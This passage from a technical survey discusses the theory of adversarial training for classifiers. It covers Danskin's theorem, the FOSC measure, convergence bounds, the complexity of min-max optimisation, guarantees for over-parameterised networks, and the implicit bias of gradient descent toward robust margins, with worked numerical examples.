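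Some theoretical work avoids the issue by assuming that the worst perturbation is unique. *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025) assumes this for every model and example, and leaves the non-unique case to future work because its gradient-based analysis would not apply. Other proofs get uniqueness by assuming that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation.

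### When the attack misses the maximum

PGD usually returns only an approximate maximiser, so the step can fail even without a tie. Suppose that the input with gradient g₂ is the only true maximiser, but PGD stops at the input with gradient g₁, whose loss is slightly lower. The step −g₁ again raises the worst-case loss at rate 2. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) warns that a poor inner solution can give a misleading or even zero direction. The hinge loss can easily produce a zero gradient because it is exactly zero once the margin exceeds 1. If the attack stops at an input with a margin of 1.1, training makes no change, even when another allowed input is misclassified.

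The effect of an inexact attack depends on where PGD stops. If it stops close to a unique maximiser and the gradient varies smoothly, the computed gradient is close to the true one, and the step still lowers φ as long as the error is smaller in norm than the true gradient. If PGD stops at a different peak, the computed gradient may be far from the true one, even when the losses at the two peaks are similar. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of Danskin's theorem for approximate maximisers, but the theorem uses the whole set of them, while ordinary adversarial training uses only one.

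Mądry and colleagues anticipated the objection about local maxima. They proposed applying the theorem to a smaller region in which the input that PGD found is the true maximum. If that input is the only maximiser in the region, their argument is correct, and the step lowers the highest loss there. The loss can still rise elsewhere in the perturbation set, as it does in catastrophic overfitting.

They also argued that the kinks of ReLU networks can be ignored because they fill zero volume. But the worst input may lie on a kink. In an example from Pauwels, the function −|x − y| is highest at y = x, which is on the kink for every x. The maximum is always 0, so its slope in x is 0, but a search that stops just to one side of the kink gets a slope of 1 or −1. Something similar can happen in a ReLU network. Between kinks, the network's outputs are linear in the input, which makes the cross-entropy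 loss convex in the input, so at least one worst input in the box lies at a corner of the box or on a kink.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when the attack is inexact, and relies instead on experimental evidence that training produces robust models.

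## When is adversarial training proved to converge?

Pauwels's theorem requires an exact worst input at every step and gives no rate. Other theorems give a rate or allow an inexact attack, but "convergence" doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. It can mean that training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient of the adversarial loss is close to zero. It can also mean that training reaches a low loss on the perturbed inputs its own attack produces, or that it reaches a robust model, which has a low loss at every point in the perturbation sets.

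A small gradient doesn't make a model robust. If the last hidden layer of a ReLU network outputs zero for every allowed input, with no unit close to switching on, the network makes the same prediction for all images. Once its output biases assign equal probability to ten equally common classes, the gradient is exactly zero, and the training loss stays at ln 10, or about 2.30. A model can also have a low loss under the training attack without being robust to other attacks, as happens after catastrophic overfitting.

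### Measuring how far the attack got

Theorems about stationary points need some measure of how well the attack solved the inner problem. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced one called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. Let f(x) be the loss at a perturbed input x with the parameters held fixed, x₀ the original input, and x̂ the point where the attack stopped. To first order, moving from x̂ to x changes the loss by (x − x̂)·∇f(x̂). FOSC is the largest such gain still available inside the perturbation set:

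c(x̂) = max over x in the perturbation set of (x − x̂)·∇f(x̂).

For a box, each coordinate contributes separately. If the loss has slope gⱼ in coordinate j, the best move takes that coordinate to whichever side of the box the slope points towards. Measured from x₀, that side is worth ε|gⱼ|, and the attack's current change δⱼ has already collected gⱼδⱼ of it. Adding up the differences gives

c(x̂) = ε‖∇f(x̂)‖₁ − (x̂ − x₀)·∇f(x̂).

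In the linear example with weights (1, 1), input (1, 0.2) and ε = 0.25, FOSC is 0.116 at the original input. It is 0.070 once the attack has pushed the second feature to its limit, and zero at the worst corner.

FOSC is never negative. It is zero at any maximum, but also wherever the gradient vanishes, including at a minimum of the loss. For example, an attack that stalls on the flat part of the hinge loss has a FOSC of zero. FOSC measures whether a gradient search can still improve from its current position, so it can be zero even when the search has found only a weak attack.

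In practice, attacks with lower FOSC were stronger. Wang and colleagues attacked a small CIFAR-10 network with ten-step PGD, sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC, and found that loss rose and accuracy fell roughly linearly as FOSC decreased. Training on weak attacks at first also gave better final robustness. Their training method therefore stops attacking an example once its FOSC falls below a threshold, and lowers that threshold from 0.5 to zero over the first 100 of 120 passes through the data. On a wide network, this method reached 48.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. Against an attack that maximises a different loss, the gain was only half a point, from 46.8% to 47.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 87.3% to 85.0%.

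### A theorem with an error floor

Let Φ(θ) be the adversarial loss averaged over the training examples. Wang and colleagues proved a bound on its gradient under three assumptions:

- The gradients of the loss with respect to the input and the parameters change smoothly as either one changes.
- Inside each perturbation set, the loss is μ-strongly concave in the input, which means that it curves downwards at least as sharply as −(μ/2)‖x‖².
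- The gradient computed on a random batch differs from the full gradient with a variance of at most σ².

Suppose that training makes T updates with a suitable step size, and that the attack always reaches a FOSC of at most c. Then the expected squared length of the gradient, averaged over the updates, satisfies

average of E‖∇Φ(θ)‖² ≤ 4σ√(LΔ/T) + 2K²c/μ.

Δ is the starting value of Φ minus its minimum, and L bounds how fast the gradient of Φ changes with the parameters. K, the cross-smoothness constant, bounds how fast the parameter gradient changes with the input.

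The term with T shrinks as training goes on, while 2K²c/μ stays put. Its origin is easy to trace. Strong concavity leaves a single worst input x*, and it forces the slope of the loss to fall at a rate of at least μ on the way there, so

μ‖x* − x̂‖² ≤ (x* − x̂)·(∇f(x̂) − ∇f(x*)).

By the definition of FOSC, (x* − x̂)·∇f(x̂) is at most c. The remaining part is at most zero, because the slope is never positive in a direction leading away from a maximum. The attack therefore stops within √(c/μ) of the worst input, and the parameter gradient there is wrong by at most K√(c/μ). The squared error is then at most K²c/μ, and the rest of the proof doubles this bound.

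With K = μ = 1 and c = 0.01, the floor is 0.02. If the other term is 0.2 after 10,000 updates, it is 0.02 after a million and 0.002 after a hundred million, but the bound never drops below 0.02 unless the attack improves. In the proof, the errors from each update add up, so weak attacks early in training also make the bound worse. The benefit that Wang and colleagues saw from weak early attacks must therefore have another explanation.

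In *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) proved a similar theorem for YOPO, a training method that needs less computation. After each full backward pass through the network, YOPO takes n attack steps that recompute only the first layer's gradient and reuse the old gradients of the later layers. With m full backward passes, part of the error floor shrinks geometrically in the total number of attack steps, mn, but another part grows with (n − 1)² because the reused gradients become stale. For a fixed number of backward passes, more attack steps can therefore make the results worse, as they also found in experiments on a robust classification problem.

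### Is the loss ever concave in the input?

These theorems depend on strong concavity, which ReLU networks violate. Between the kinks of such a network, as noted earlier, the cross-entropy loss is convex in the input, so it can't curve downwards as strong concavity requires.

The logistic loss of a linear classifier is also convex in the input. If it were concave, FOSC would be an upper limit on how much loss the attack had missed. In the two-feature example, FOSC at the original input is 0.116, but moving to the worst corner raises the loss by 0.140.

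Smooth activation functions remove the kinks in the loss but don't make it concave. When Mądry and colleagues ran restarts, the loss dipped between the points where the runs ended. This is also evidence against the assumption of strong concavity, because a strongly concave loss has only one peak.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ReLU networks break the conditions of Danskin's theorem, and describe the inner problem as typically non-concave. Seidman and colleagues note that their smoothness assumption rules out ReLU. Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019), in *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, make even stronger assumptions. Their method updates the parameters and the perturbations together, and they prove that it converges to a saddle point if the loss is convex in the parameters and strictly concave in the perturbation. They say that deep networks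 clearly don't meet these conditions. Logistic regression doesn't either, because its loss is convex in the perturbation.

### Charging the adversary for distance

Both groups who assume strong concavity in the input justify it by citing Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. That paper does obtain a concave inner problem, but by changing the objective. Instead of a fixed budget, the adversary pays a price γ for distance and maximises

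loss(θ, x) − γ·cost(x, x₀).

Let the cost be half the squared Euclidean distance, and suppose the loss has smooth gradients in the input, with upward curvature of at most M. The cost term contributes a downward curvature of γ, so when γ exceeds M the whole expression is (γ − M)-strongly concave. It then has one maximum, and gradient ascent converges to it at a geometric rate.

For weights (1, 1) in the two-feature example, M is 0.5. At γ = 2 the adversary moves the input from (1, 0.2) to about (0.857, 0.057) and stops there, because moving it further would add more to the distance penalty than to the loss.

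Training on these inputs provably approaches a stationary point of the new objective. The average squared gradient norm falls as 1/√T, the usual rate for non-convex training. If the attack is inexact, the bound again includes an error that does not shrink with more training. This error has γ − M in the denominator, where Wang and colleagues have μ.

The penalised objective also bounds the worst-case loss under an ordinary budget. If the adversary's average cost is at most ρ, the average loss on the same data is at most γρ plus the average of the penalised maximum. In the example, the penalised maximum is 0.296. A Euclidean budget of 0.25 corresponds to a cost of 0.031, so the bound is 0.359, and the true worst-case loss is 0.357. The bound is much looser when the budget is far from the distance the adversary chose under the penalty. At a budget of 1, the bound is 1.30 and the true worst-case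 loss is 0.81.

This approach works only for small perturbations. At the adversary's best point, the distance moved equals the slope of the loss divided by γ. A network whose loss curves sharply needs a large γ, so its adversary hardly moves. Sinha and colleagues promise "small to moderate" robustness, and say that for large perturbations their method becomes a heuristic like the others. In their experiments, it matched or beat other training methods against imperceptible attacks and did worse against large ones. It took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

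The theorem also requires smooth activations. Sinha and colleagues prove that the penalised inner problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and they use the exponential linear unit, which is smooth. Concavity still has to be checked, because the theorem assumes the inner problem is strongly concave for every training image. With the γ they chose for MNIST, this held for 98% of the images.

None of this supports assuming that the unpenalised loss is concave inside a box, because all the concavity comes from the penalty term, which PGD training doesn't have.

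### How hard is the general problem?

In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) studied smooth objectives that are neither convex for the minimiser nor concave for the maximiser. Such an objective may have no saddle point, and they proved that deciding whether even an approximate one exists is NP-hard. They therefore turned to local equilibria, where neither player can gain more than a small amount τ by moving a short distance. A local equilibrium always exists if that distance is short enough relative to τ.

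Finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution is certain to exist but may be hard to locate. The standard example is to start at one end of a path in a huge network and find another end, given only a rule that lists each point's neighbours. Another end must exist, but following the path to it may take exponentially many steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium is also PPAD-complete, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

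Daskalakis and colleagues also proved a limit that does not depend on any conjecture. An algorithm that can query only the objective's values and gradients needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of 1/τ, the dimension and the two smoothness constants. For plain minimisation, by contrast, gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum with a number of queries proportional to 1/τ.

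Their hardness proof did not cover adversarial training, because it used coupled constraints, in which one player's choice limits the other's. In adversarial training, the perturbation set does not depend on the parameters. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) simplified and strengthened the result but still relied on coupled constraints. It showed that when the two players face different coupled constraints, the problem is hard even for a bilinear objective, which is linear in each player's choice when the other's is fixed.

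*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that finding a local equilibrium is PPAD-hard even when each player chooses a point in a box and neither player's choice restricts the other's. No method can therefore find one in time polynomial in 1/τ and the size of the problem unless every PPAD problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

The earlier constructions used an objective of the form F(x)·(x − y), where x and y are the players' choices. Its gradient contains an unwanted term proportional to x − y, and the ties kept that term small by holding x close to y. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead make many copies of each variable and add a different multiple of (x − y)² to each copy. In at least a few copies, the gradient of the added term nearly cancels the unwanted term.

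Minimisation is much easier because gradient descent on a smooth function lowers the function at each sufficiently small step, so it cannot cycle. When one player descends and the other ascends, no such quantity has to fall, and the players can cycle. For example, if the objective is xy and x descends, then y ascends, each with a step size of 1, the pair moves from (1, 0) to (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1) and back to (1, 0), without ever reaching the saddle point at (0, 0).

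These are worst-case results about specially built functions, and the losses of trained networks may be easier. The goal of adversarial training is also to find an x with a small worst-case value, which a local equilibrium may not provide. Daskalakis and colleagues use the objective (x − y)², with x minimising and y maximising over the interval from 0 to 1, to show that a saddle point may not exist. The worst-case value for a given x is the larger of x² and (1 − x)², which reaches its minimum of 1/4 at x = 1/2. But every pair with x = y is a local equilibrium, because the objective is flat there to first order. This includes (0, 0), even though x = 0 has a worst-case value of 1, the highest possible. The hardness results therefore do not settle how hard it is to find a stationary point of the adversarial loss, but they do rule out a fast general-purpose solver for local equilibria that would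 make concavity unnecessary.

### Rates for concave adversaries

When the objective is concave in the adversary's variable, fast algorithms exist. *A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* (Zhang, Xu and So, 2026) gives the best rates so far, and its lower bounds show that no method in a broad class of gradient methods can scale better with the accuracy τ. The paper uses two measures of success. Optimisation stationarity requires the worst-case loss to have a small gradient after smoothing to handle its kinks. Game stationarity requires both players' gradients to be small, allowing for the constraints.

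| Objective in the adversary's variable | Measure | Gradient evaluations grow as | Effect of halving τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | Either | √κ · τ⁻² | 4 times as many |
| Concave | Game stationarity | τ⁻⁵ᐟ² | 5.7 times as many |
| Concave | Optimisation stationarity | τ⁻³ | 8 times as many |

Here κ is the smoothness constant divided by the strong concavity constant. Earlier methods that matched these powers of τ in the concave case had to solve a series of auxiliary problems. The new method needs at most three gradient evaluations per iteration and no inner loop. Simpler single-loop methods had much weaker guarantees, such as τ⁻⁶ for plain descent-ascent under optimisation stationarity.

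These rates assume exact gradients rather than gradients from random batches. The larger obstacle for adversarial training is that the objective must be concave in the adversary's variables. This holds in the applications that Zhang, Xu and So list, where the adversary chooses weights on training examples or on groups of people and the objective is linear in those weights. It generally does not hold when the adversary changes the pixels of an image, so the theorem does not cover PGD training. The penalised objective of Sinha and colleagues fits the strongly concave case if γ is large enough, the activations are smooth and the inputs stay in a bounded set.

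Limiting the adversary to a finite list of choices is another way to get concavity. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *A Single-Loop Smoothed Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm for Nonconvex-Concave Min-Max Problems*, write robust training as minimising the largest of several average losses, each computed on a different perturbed version of the data. The largest loss equals the maximum weighted sum of the losses over non-negative weights that add up to 1, and this sum is linear, and therefore concave, in the weights.

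To prevent cycling, their method adds a penalty that keeps the parameters near a slowly moving average of their past values. It needs on the order of τ⁻² iterations for a finite list, under some regularity conditions, and τ⁻⁴ for concave problems in general. They applied it to robust training on MNIST. But in this formulation the adversary can use only the perturbed versions on the list and picks one mixture of them for the whole data set, whereas in PGD training it searches the entire box separately for each image.

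### Very wide networks

Other proofs drop the concavity assumption and aim to show that training reaches a low loss, instead of a small gradient, when the network has very many units in each layer. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) considers a ReLU network with H hidden weight matrices and m units per layer, starting from random weights. Each training step uses the full data set and then projects the weights back into a region B(R), in which each weight matrix lies within R/√m of its starting value.

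They define an attack very broadly, as any rule that takes the current weights and an input and returns a point in the perturbation set. Let A(W) be the average loss of weights W on the points that the training attack returns, and let Φ(W) be the true adversarial loss as before. If m is at least of order R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷, and also at least of order d² for inputs with d coordinates, then with high probability

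lowest A(W) during training ≤ lowest Φ(W) in B(R) + τ.

The number of steps grows only as R²H²/τ², but the required width is extreme. Halving τ multiplies it by 2⁷ = 128, and doubling the depth multiplies it by 2¹⁶ = 65,536. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not use depth, so a deeper network can only weaken the bound. For two-layer networks with smooth activations, they need no projection, and a width of order R⁴/τ² is enough.

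The proof treats training as a repeated game. At each step, the attack generates a new set of perturbed inputs, and gradient descent updates the weights to reduce the loss on them. In a very wide network, each weight needs to move only slightly to change the output substantially, and over such small movements the output is almost linear in the weights. The loss on any fixed set of perturbed inputs is therefore almost convex in the weights.

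A standard result in online learning shows that, on such a sequence of convex losses, gradient descent's average loss is at most slightly higher than that of any single choice of weights, including the most robust weights in B(R). The attack generates its inputs to raise the loss of the weights being trained, but every input lies in a perturbation set, so the most robust weights can't have a higher loss on these inputs than their worst-case loss.

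This argument does not depend on the quality of the attack, so unlike the earlier theorems, it holds even when the attack is inexact or changes discontinuously with the weights.

### An attack that does nothing

The same freedom means that the theorem does not by itself guarantee robustness. Gao and colleagues point out that the definition of an attack includes the rule that returns every input unchanged. With that rule, A(W) is the ordinary clean loss, and the theorem guarantees only that ordinary training reaches a clean loss no higher than the best achievable worst-case loss plus τ.

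The two-feature example shows that weights can satisfy the inequality and still have a higher worst-case loss than the weights they are compared with. At ε = 0.25 under the max norm, weights (1, 1) satisfy it because their clean loss of 0.263 is lower than the worst-case loss of weights (1, 0), which is 0.387. But the worst-case loss of weights (1, 1) is 0.403.

A weaker attack makes the left side of the theorem's inequality smaller, and so makes the inequality easier to satisfy. Robustness requires a bound on Φ(W) at the trained weights. Φ(W) is A(W) plus the loss the attack missed at those weights, and the theorem doesn't bound the missed loss.

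If the attack always finds the true maximum, A and Φ are equal, and the theorem guarantees that training comes within τ of the lowest adversarial loss in the region. This is stronger than the stationary-point theorems, which guarantee only a small gradient. But finding the true maximum is NP-hard for ReLU networks. Gao and colleagues leave for future work the question of extending the guarantee to attacks other than the one used in training.

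### Is there a robust network to find?

The bound is useful only if B(R) contains weights with a low worst-case loss. Gao and colleagues show that it does for two-layer networks, if R and the width are large enough. They assume that an infinitely wide network can represent, near its random starting weights, a classifier that fits every perturbation set. A wide enough finite network can then approximate that classifier. But the width needed is in general exponential in the number of input coordinates, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Gao and colleagues offer the result only as qualitative guidance.

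Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, replaced the exponential width with a polynomial one for two-layer ReLU networks, and needed no projection step. Their improvement depends on how far apart the training inputs are. They scale every input to length 1 and let D be the smallest distance between any two of them, even two with the same label. For a Euclidean budget ε, they define the separation as

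s = D(D − 2ε),

which is positive only if no two perturbation sets touch. With n training examples, a width polynomial in d and (n/τ)^(1/s) is enough for training to reach a loss of at most τ under its own attack. The number of steps is also polynomial in (n/τ)^(1/s).

Their proof constructs a robust classifier directly. For each training input xᵢ, it takes a polynomial of the dot product xᵢ·x that is close to 1 when x is near xᵢ and close to 0 when x is near any other training input. Multiplying each polynomial by its label yᵢ and adding them up gives roughly a lookup table, which returns the right label throughout each perturbation set because the sets don't overlap. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues then show that a wide ReLU network can approximate this function while its weights stay close to their random starting values. The classifier fits the training data, but its construction gives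 no reason to expect it to do well on new inputs.

The width is polynomial only when s is not too small. Random inputs in many dimensions are about 1.22 apart on this scale, and Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues say practical budgets are at most 0.05. These values give s = 1.37 and an exponent 1/s of 0.73. If two training images are near-duplicates only 0.15 apart, s drops to 0.0075 and the exponent rises to 133. With 50,000 training examples and τ = 0.1, (n/τ)^(1/s) then has more than 700 digits.

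They checked 500 random CIFAR-10 training images and found that very few had a close neighbour. They suggest leaving out those few and counting them as errors. The guarantee still concerns the loss under the training attack, so the theorem also holds for an attack that does nothing.

A network needs some extra size to be able to fit arbitrary data robustly. Gao and colleagues measure a network's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of points to which it can assign every possible combination of two labels. Some networks with a VC dimension of order n ln n can fit any n points, but fitting the whole ball around each of n well-separated points, whatever their labels, requires a VC dimension of at least order nd. This is consistent with Mądry and colleagues' finding that larger networks fitted perturbed inputs better. But the lower bound applies to networks that can fit every possible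 labelling, and real images with regular labels may need less.

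## Which classifier does training approach, and how fast?

When a model can fit every perturbed training input, as very wide networks can, many different parameter settings reach almost the same low loss, so the training algorithm determines which one results. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) defines implicit bias as the tendency of gradient methods to produce solutions with properties that nobody specified.

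The clearest results concern linear classifiers. Under the max norm, the worst-case margin of an example is y w·x − ε‖w‖₁. The training data are robustly separable if some weights w make this margin positive for every example. Doubling those weights doubles every worst-case margin and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimise it. Gradient descent therefore makes the weights grow forever, but the predictions depend only on their direction, w/‖w‖₂.

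Ordinary training approaches the direction with the largest margin, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training input. Adversarial training approaches the direction with the largest robust margin. A direction's robust margin is the smallest worst-case margin in the training set when the weights have Euclidean length 1.

In the earlier example, with input (1, 0.2), label +1 and ε = 0.25, ordinary and adversarial training approach different directions. Each gradient step adds a positive multiple of the input it trains on to the weights, so ordinary training starting from zero only moves along (1, 0.2). Adversarial training adds multiples of (0.75, −0.05) while the second weight is positive, and multiples of (0.75, 0.45) while it is negative. The second weight therefore stays near zero while the first keeps growing, and the direction tends to (1, 0).

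With several examples, each example's share of a step is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(m)), where m is its worst-case margin. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest worst-case margins come to dominate the step and determine the direction of the weights.

### The budget and the norm

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, proved that adversarial training approaches the direction with the largest robust margin, provided the steps are small enough. Two norms enter this result. The adversary's norm defines the perturbation set, but gradient descent favours weights that are short in the Euclidean norm. The limit therefore need not be the direction that withstands the largest possible max-norm change. In the one-example case it gets closer as the training budget rises:

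| Training | Limiting direction | Smallest max-norm change that alters the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0.98, 0.20) | 0.87 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | (0.99, 0.11) | 0.92 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.25 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |

Above ε = 1, the example is no longer robustly separable, and the best weights are zero. More generally, Li and colleagues show that when ε is too large for the data to be robustly separable, the adversarial loss has a single finite minimiser. Adversarial training is then equivalent to ordinary training with an explicit penalty on the size of the weights, so the objective alone determines the classifier, without any implicit bias.

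A Euclidean budget doesn't change the limiting direction. The adversary takes ε‖w‖₂ off every margin, the same amount for all weights of length 1, so the direction with the largest margin also has the largest robust margin. But the speed can change a great deal. If the largest margin is γ, the adversary reduces it to γ − ε, and the weights must grow longer to reach a given loss. The part of the weights that points away from the limit stays bounded, so these longer weights are better aligned with the limit.

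Li and colleagues exploit this by setting ε just below γ, with a gap that depends on the planned number of steps T. One minus the cosine of the angle between the classifier and its limiting direction then falls as 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ln T for ordinary training. On a data set of four points, with ε at 95% of γ, adversarial training also lowered the clean loss much faster than ordinary training. But the theorem's choice of ε requires knowing γ in advance, and if ε were slightly above γ, the perturbed data would no longer be separable.

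### Any constant step size, but a slow approach

For the max norm, the proof by Li and colleagues needs step sizes that shrink exponentially with the square root of the number of features. Feng and Paudice removed that restriction. Their theorem covers full-batch gradient descent on the adversarial logistic loss with any constant step size η. The direction error, meaning the distance between w/‖w‖₂ and the limiting direction, is at most a constant times

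ln ln t / ln t

after t steps. The earlier proof gave 1/√(ln t), which shrinks more slowly.

The proof splits the weights into parts parallel and perpendicular to the limiting direction. Every worst-case input has a component of at least γ along that direction, where γ is now the largest robust margin, so each step makes progress along it, and the total progress after t steps is at least (1/γ) ln(1 + ηγ²t/2). To control the perpendicular part, Feng and Paudice compare the weights with a moving reference point whose loss they can calculate. Because the adversarial loss is convex in the weights of a linear model, a step can't take the weights much further from a reference point with lower loss. The perpendicular part therefore grows no faster than ln ln t.

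They also show that the rate can't be improved in general. Take two examples with label +1, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and a budget of 0.25. With positive weights, the worst-case inputs are (0.25, 0) and (0.25, 0.25), and the best direction is (1, 0). The second example keeps increasing the second weight, but by less and less as the gap between its margin and the first example's grows. The first weight grows like 4 ln t and the second like 4 ln ln t, so the direction error is asymptotically ln ln t / ln t.

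That ratio is about 0.19 at a million steps and 0.12 at a trillion, which correspond to angles of 11 and 7 degrees. The exact errors at those times also depend on the step size. The slow approach reduces robustness only a little in this example, because the robust margin is 0.25 times the cosine of the angle. At 11 degrees, the margin is 98% of the best possible. The same angle would reduce the margin more on data where the best direction is a compromise between examples that favour different directions.

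### A data set for every time limit

On any fixed robustly separable data set, the same theorem implies that the adversarial loss falls roughly as 1/t. The constant factor depends on the data, and Feng and Paudice prove that no single bound holds for all data sets. For every budget ε below 2 and every number of steps T above 64/ε, they construct a data set on which the loss after T steps exceeds ln(1 + ε/192) for every constant step size.

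Their data set has a single example with label +1:

x = (2, 1/q, 1/q, …, 1/q), with q = 4T² and q² small features.

For T = 100, this means 1.6 billion features of size 1/40,000. With ε = 1, the adversary can flip any of them, so the most robust classifier ignores them all and relies on the first feature.

Gradient descent has trouble keeping the weights on the small features at zero. When all weights are zero, the perturbation doesn't affect the loss, so the first step uses the clean input and makes each of these small weights slightly positive. The adversary then changes each small feature to roughly −1, and if η is large, the next step moves each small weight to about −η. The step after that brings it back above zero. Over 100 steps, the first feature adds at most 100η to the worst-case margin, while the small weights together reduce it by at least 5,000η, even when they are closest to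 zero.

For T = 100 and ε = 1, the proof implies that a step size above about 0.007 leaves the example misclassified with a loss above 17. Smaller steps avoid this, but after 100 steps the worst-case margin is still below 0.7 and the loss is above 0.40. The loss starts at 0.69, so no constant step size halves it. The general bound, ln(1 + ε/192), is only 0.005 at ε = 1, which greatly understates the difficulty of this case.

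If training continues indefinitely on the same data, the loss tends to zero, but the small weights keep crossing zero and the loss rises infinitely often. By contrast, Feng and Paudice recount that Wu and colleagues proved in 2024 that the loss of ordinary logistic regression eventually falls at every step, and that a large step size chosen for a run of T steps can reduce it to about 1/T².

The construction needs 16T⁴ + 1 features, which limits its practical relevance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, enough for fewer than four steps, but the theorem applies only from T = 33, which requires 19 million. At a budget of 8/255, T must exceed 2,040, and the example would need about 280 trillion features. With only a few weak features, the oscillation can be harmless. In the two-feature example with ε = 0.25, the first weight's growth adds 0.56 to the worst-case margin at each step, while the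 second weight's overshoot subtracts at most 0.02. The theorem therefore rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't imply that training on images will stall.

### Training on a fresh example at every step

Practical training picks examples at random, so every step is noisy. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, shows that for some models this noise averages out when the number of features d is large. The analysis covers linear predictors and related models, such as logistic regression, on data drawn from one or two Gaussian clusters. Each step uses a new example and its exact worst-case perturbation under a limit on the Euclidean norm. If the number of steps grows in proportion to d, the adversarial loss follows a curve given by a system of differential equations, and random deviations from that curve shrink almost as fast as 1/√d. The equations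 don't require a tiny learning rate, so they apply at realistic training speeds.

Linear regression shows what the equations reveal. If a prediction is off by r, the worst perturbation makes it off by |r| + ε‖w‖₂. Squaring, halving and averaging over Gaussian data gives an adversarial loss of

R + ε√(2/π)·‖w‖₂·√(2R) + ½ε²‖w‖₂²,

where R is half the average squared error on clean inputs. The last term is the penalty used in ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks weights towards zero. The middle term makes the strength of the penalty change during training. Writing q for ‖w‖₂/√(2R) and k for ε√(2/π), the gradient is that of ridge regression with penalty strength

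λ = (ε² + k/q) / (1 + kq)

and with the learning rate multiplied by 1 + kq. The penalty is strong while the error is large compared with the weights, and it weakens as the error falls.

If q stabilises, as it did in Sabelli's simulations, so does λ. In a direction where the data have variance v, training then recovers a fraction v/(v + λ) of the true weight. With λ = 0.5, it recovers 91% of the weight in a direction of variance 5 but only 17% in one of variance 0.1. A Euclidean budget can therefore change the direction of the solution, unlike in separable classification.

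When all directions have variance 1, the labels contain no noise and the learning rate is very small, training recovers the true weights for budgets ε up to 0.80 and gives zero weights from 1.25 upwards. At ε = 1 it gives exactly half the true weights.

The learning rate also matters more than in ordinary training. In noise-free ordinary regression, every example has zero error at the solution, so the random steps shrink to zero even at a constant learning rate. In the adversarial version, each example still has a worst-case error and a gradient at the solution, so a constant learning rate keeps moving the weights away from it. Sabelli proves that no constant learning rate guarantees a steady approach. Feng and Paudice can allow any constant learning rate because their loss and its gradient tend to zero.

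In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues give exact formulas for the linear classifier that minimises the adversarial training loss when the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion. They don't describe how training reaches that classifier. In their model, training can defend some directions in the data without any loss of accuracy.

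### Slow margins in a small ReLU network

According to *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Lyu and Zhu extended the result of Li and colleagues to deep models in 2022. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) gives a sharp result about speed, but for ordinary training, with no adversary. Its network has two ReLU units and a one-dimensional input, and learns to give the inputs −1 and 1 opposite labels. The most robust boundary is at 0, at distance 1 from both points.

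Gradient descent does approach this boundary, but for almost every starting point with a low enough loss the remaining distance shrinks only as 1/ln t. If the units compute max(0, w₁x + b₁) and max(0, w₂x + b₂), and the network outputs the first minus the second, the boundary eventually lies at

(b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator tends to a constant determined by the starting weights, and the denominator grows only like ln t. A common initialisation sets both biases to zero, which puts the boundary in the best place. Training then moves the boundary away and brings it back very slowly.

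Of 10,000 simulated runs, 2,368 reached a low loss, and in about a tenth of those the numerator was approaching a size of at least 1. Such a run needs a denominator of about 100 to get within 0.01 of the best margin, which would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps. But at the simulations' step size of 0.05, the formula gives a margin of about 0.92 after a million steps for a run with a numerator of 1, so the slow rate mostly affects the last few per cent of the margin.

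Faster methods exist for linear models. One increases the step size as the loss falls, and its margin gap shrinks as 1/t. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that in a ReLU network such large steps can overshoot and switch units off permanently.

### Curvature during adversarial training

Feng and Paudice measured sharpness during the training of larger networks. Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the parameter direction where it bends most. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature h, each gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηh, so once h exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots and lands farther from the bottom. In ordinary full-batch training of neural networks, sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and then hover there, a pattern known as the edge of stability.

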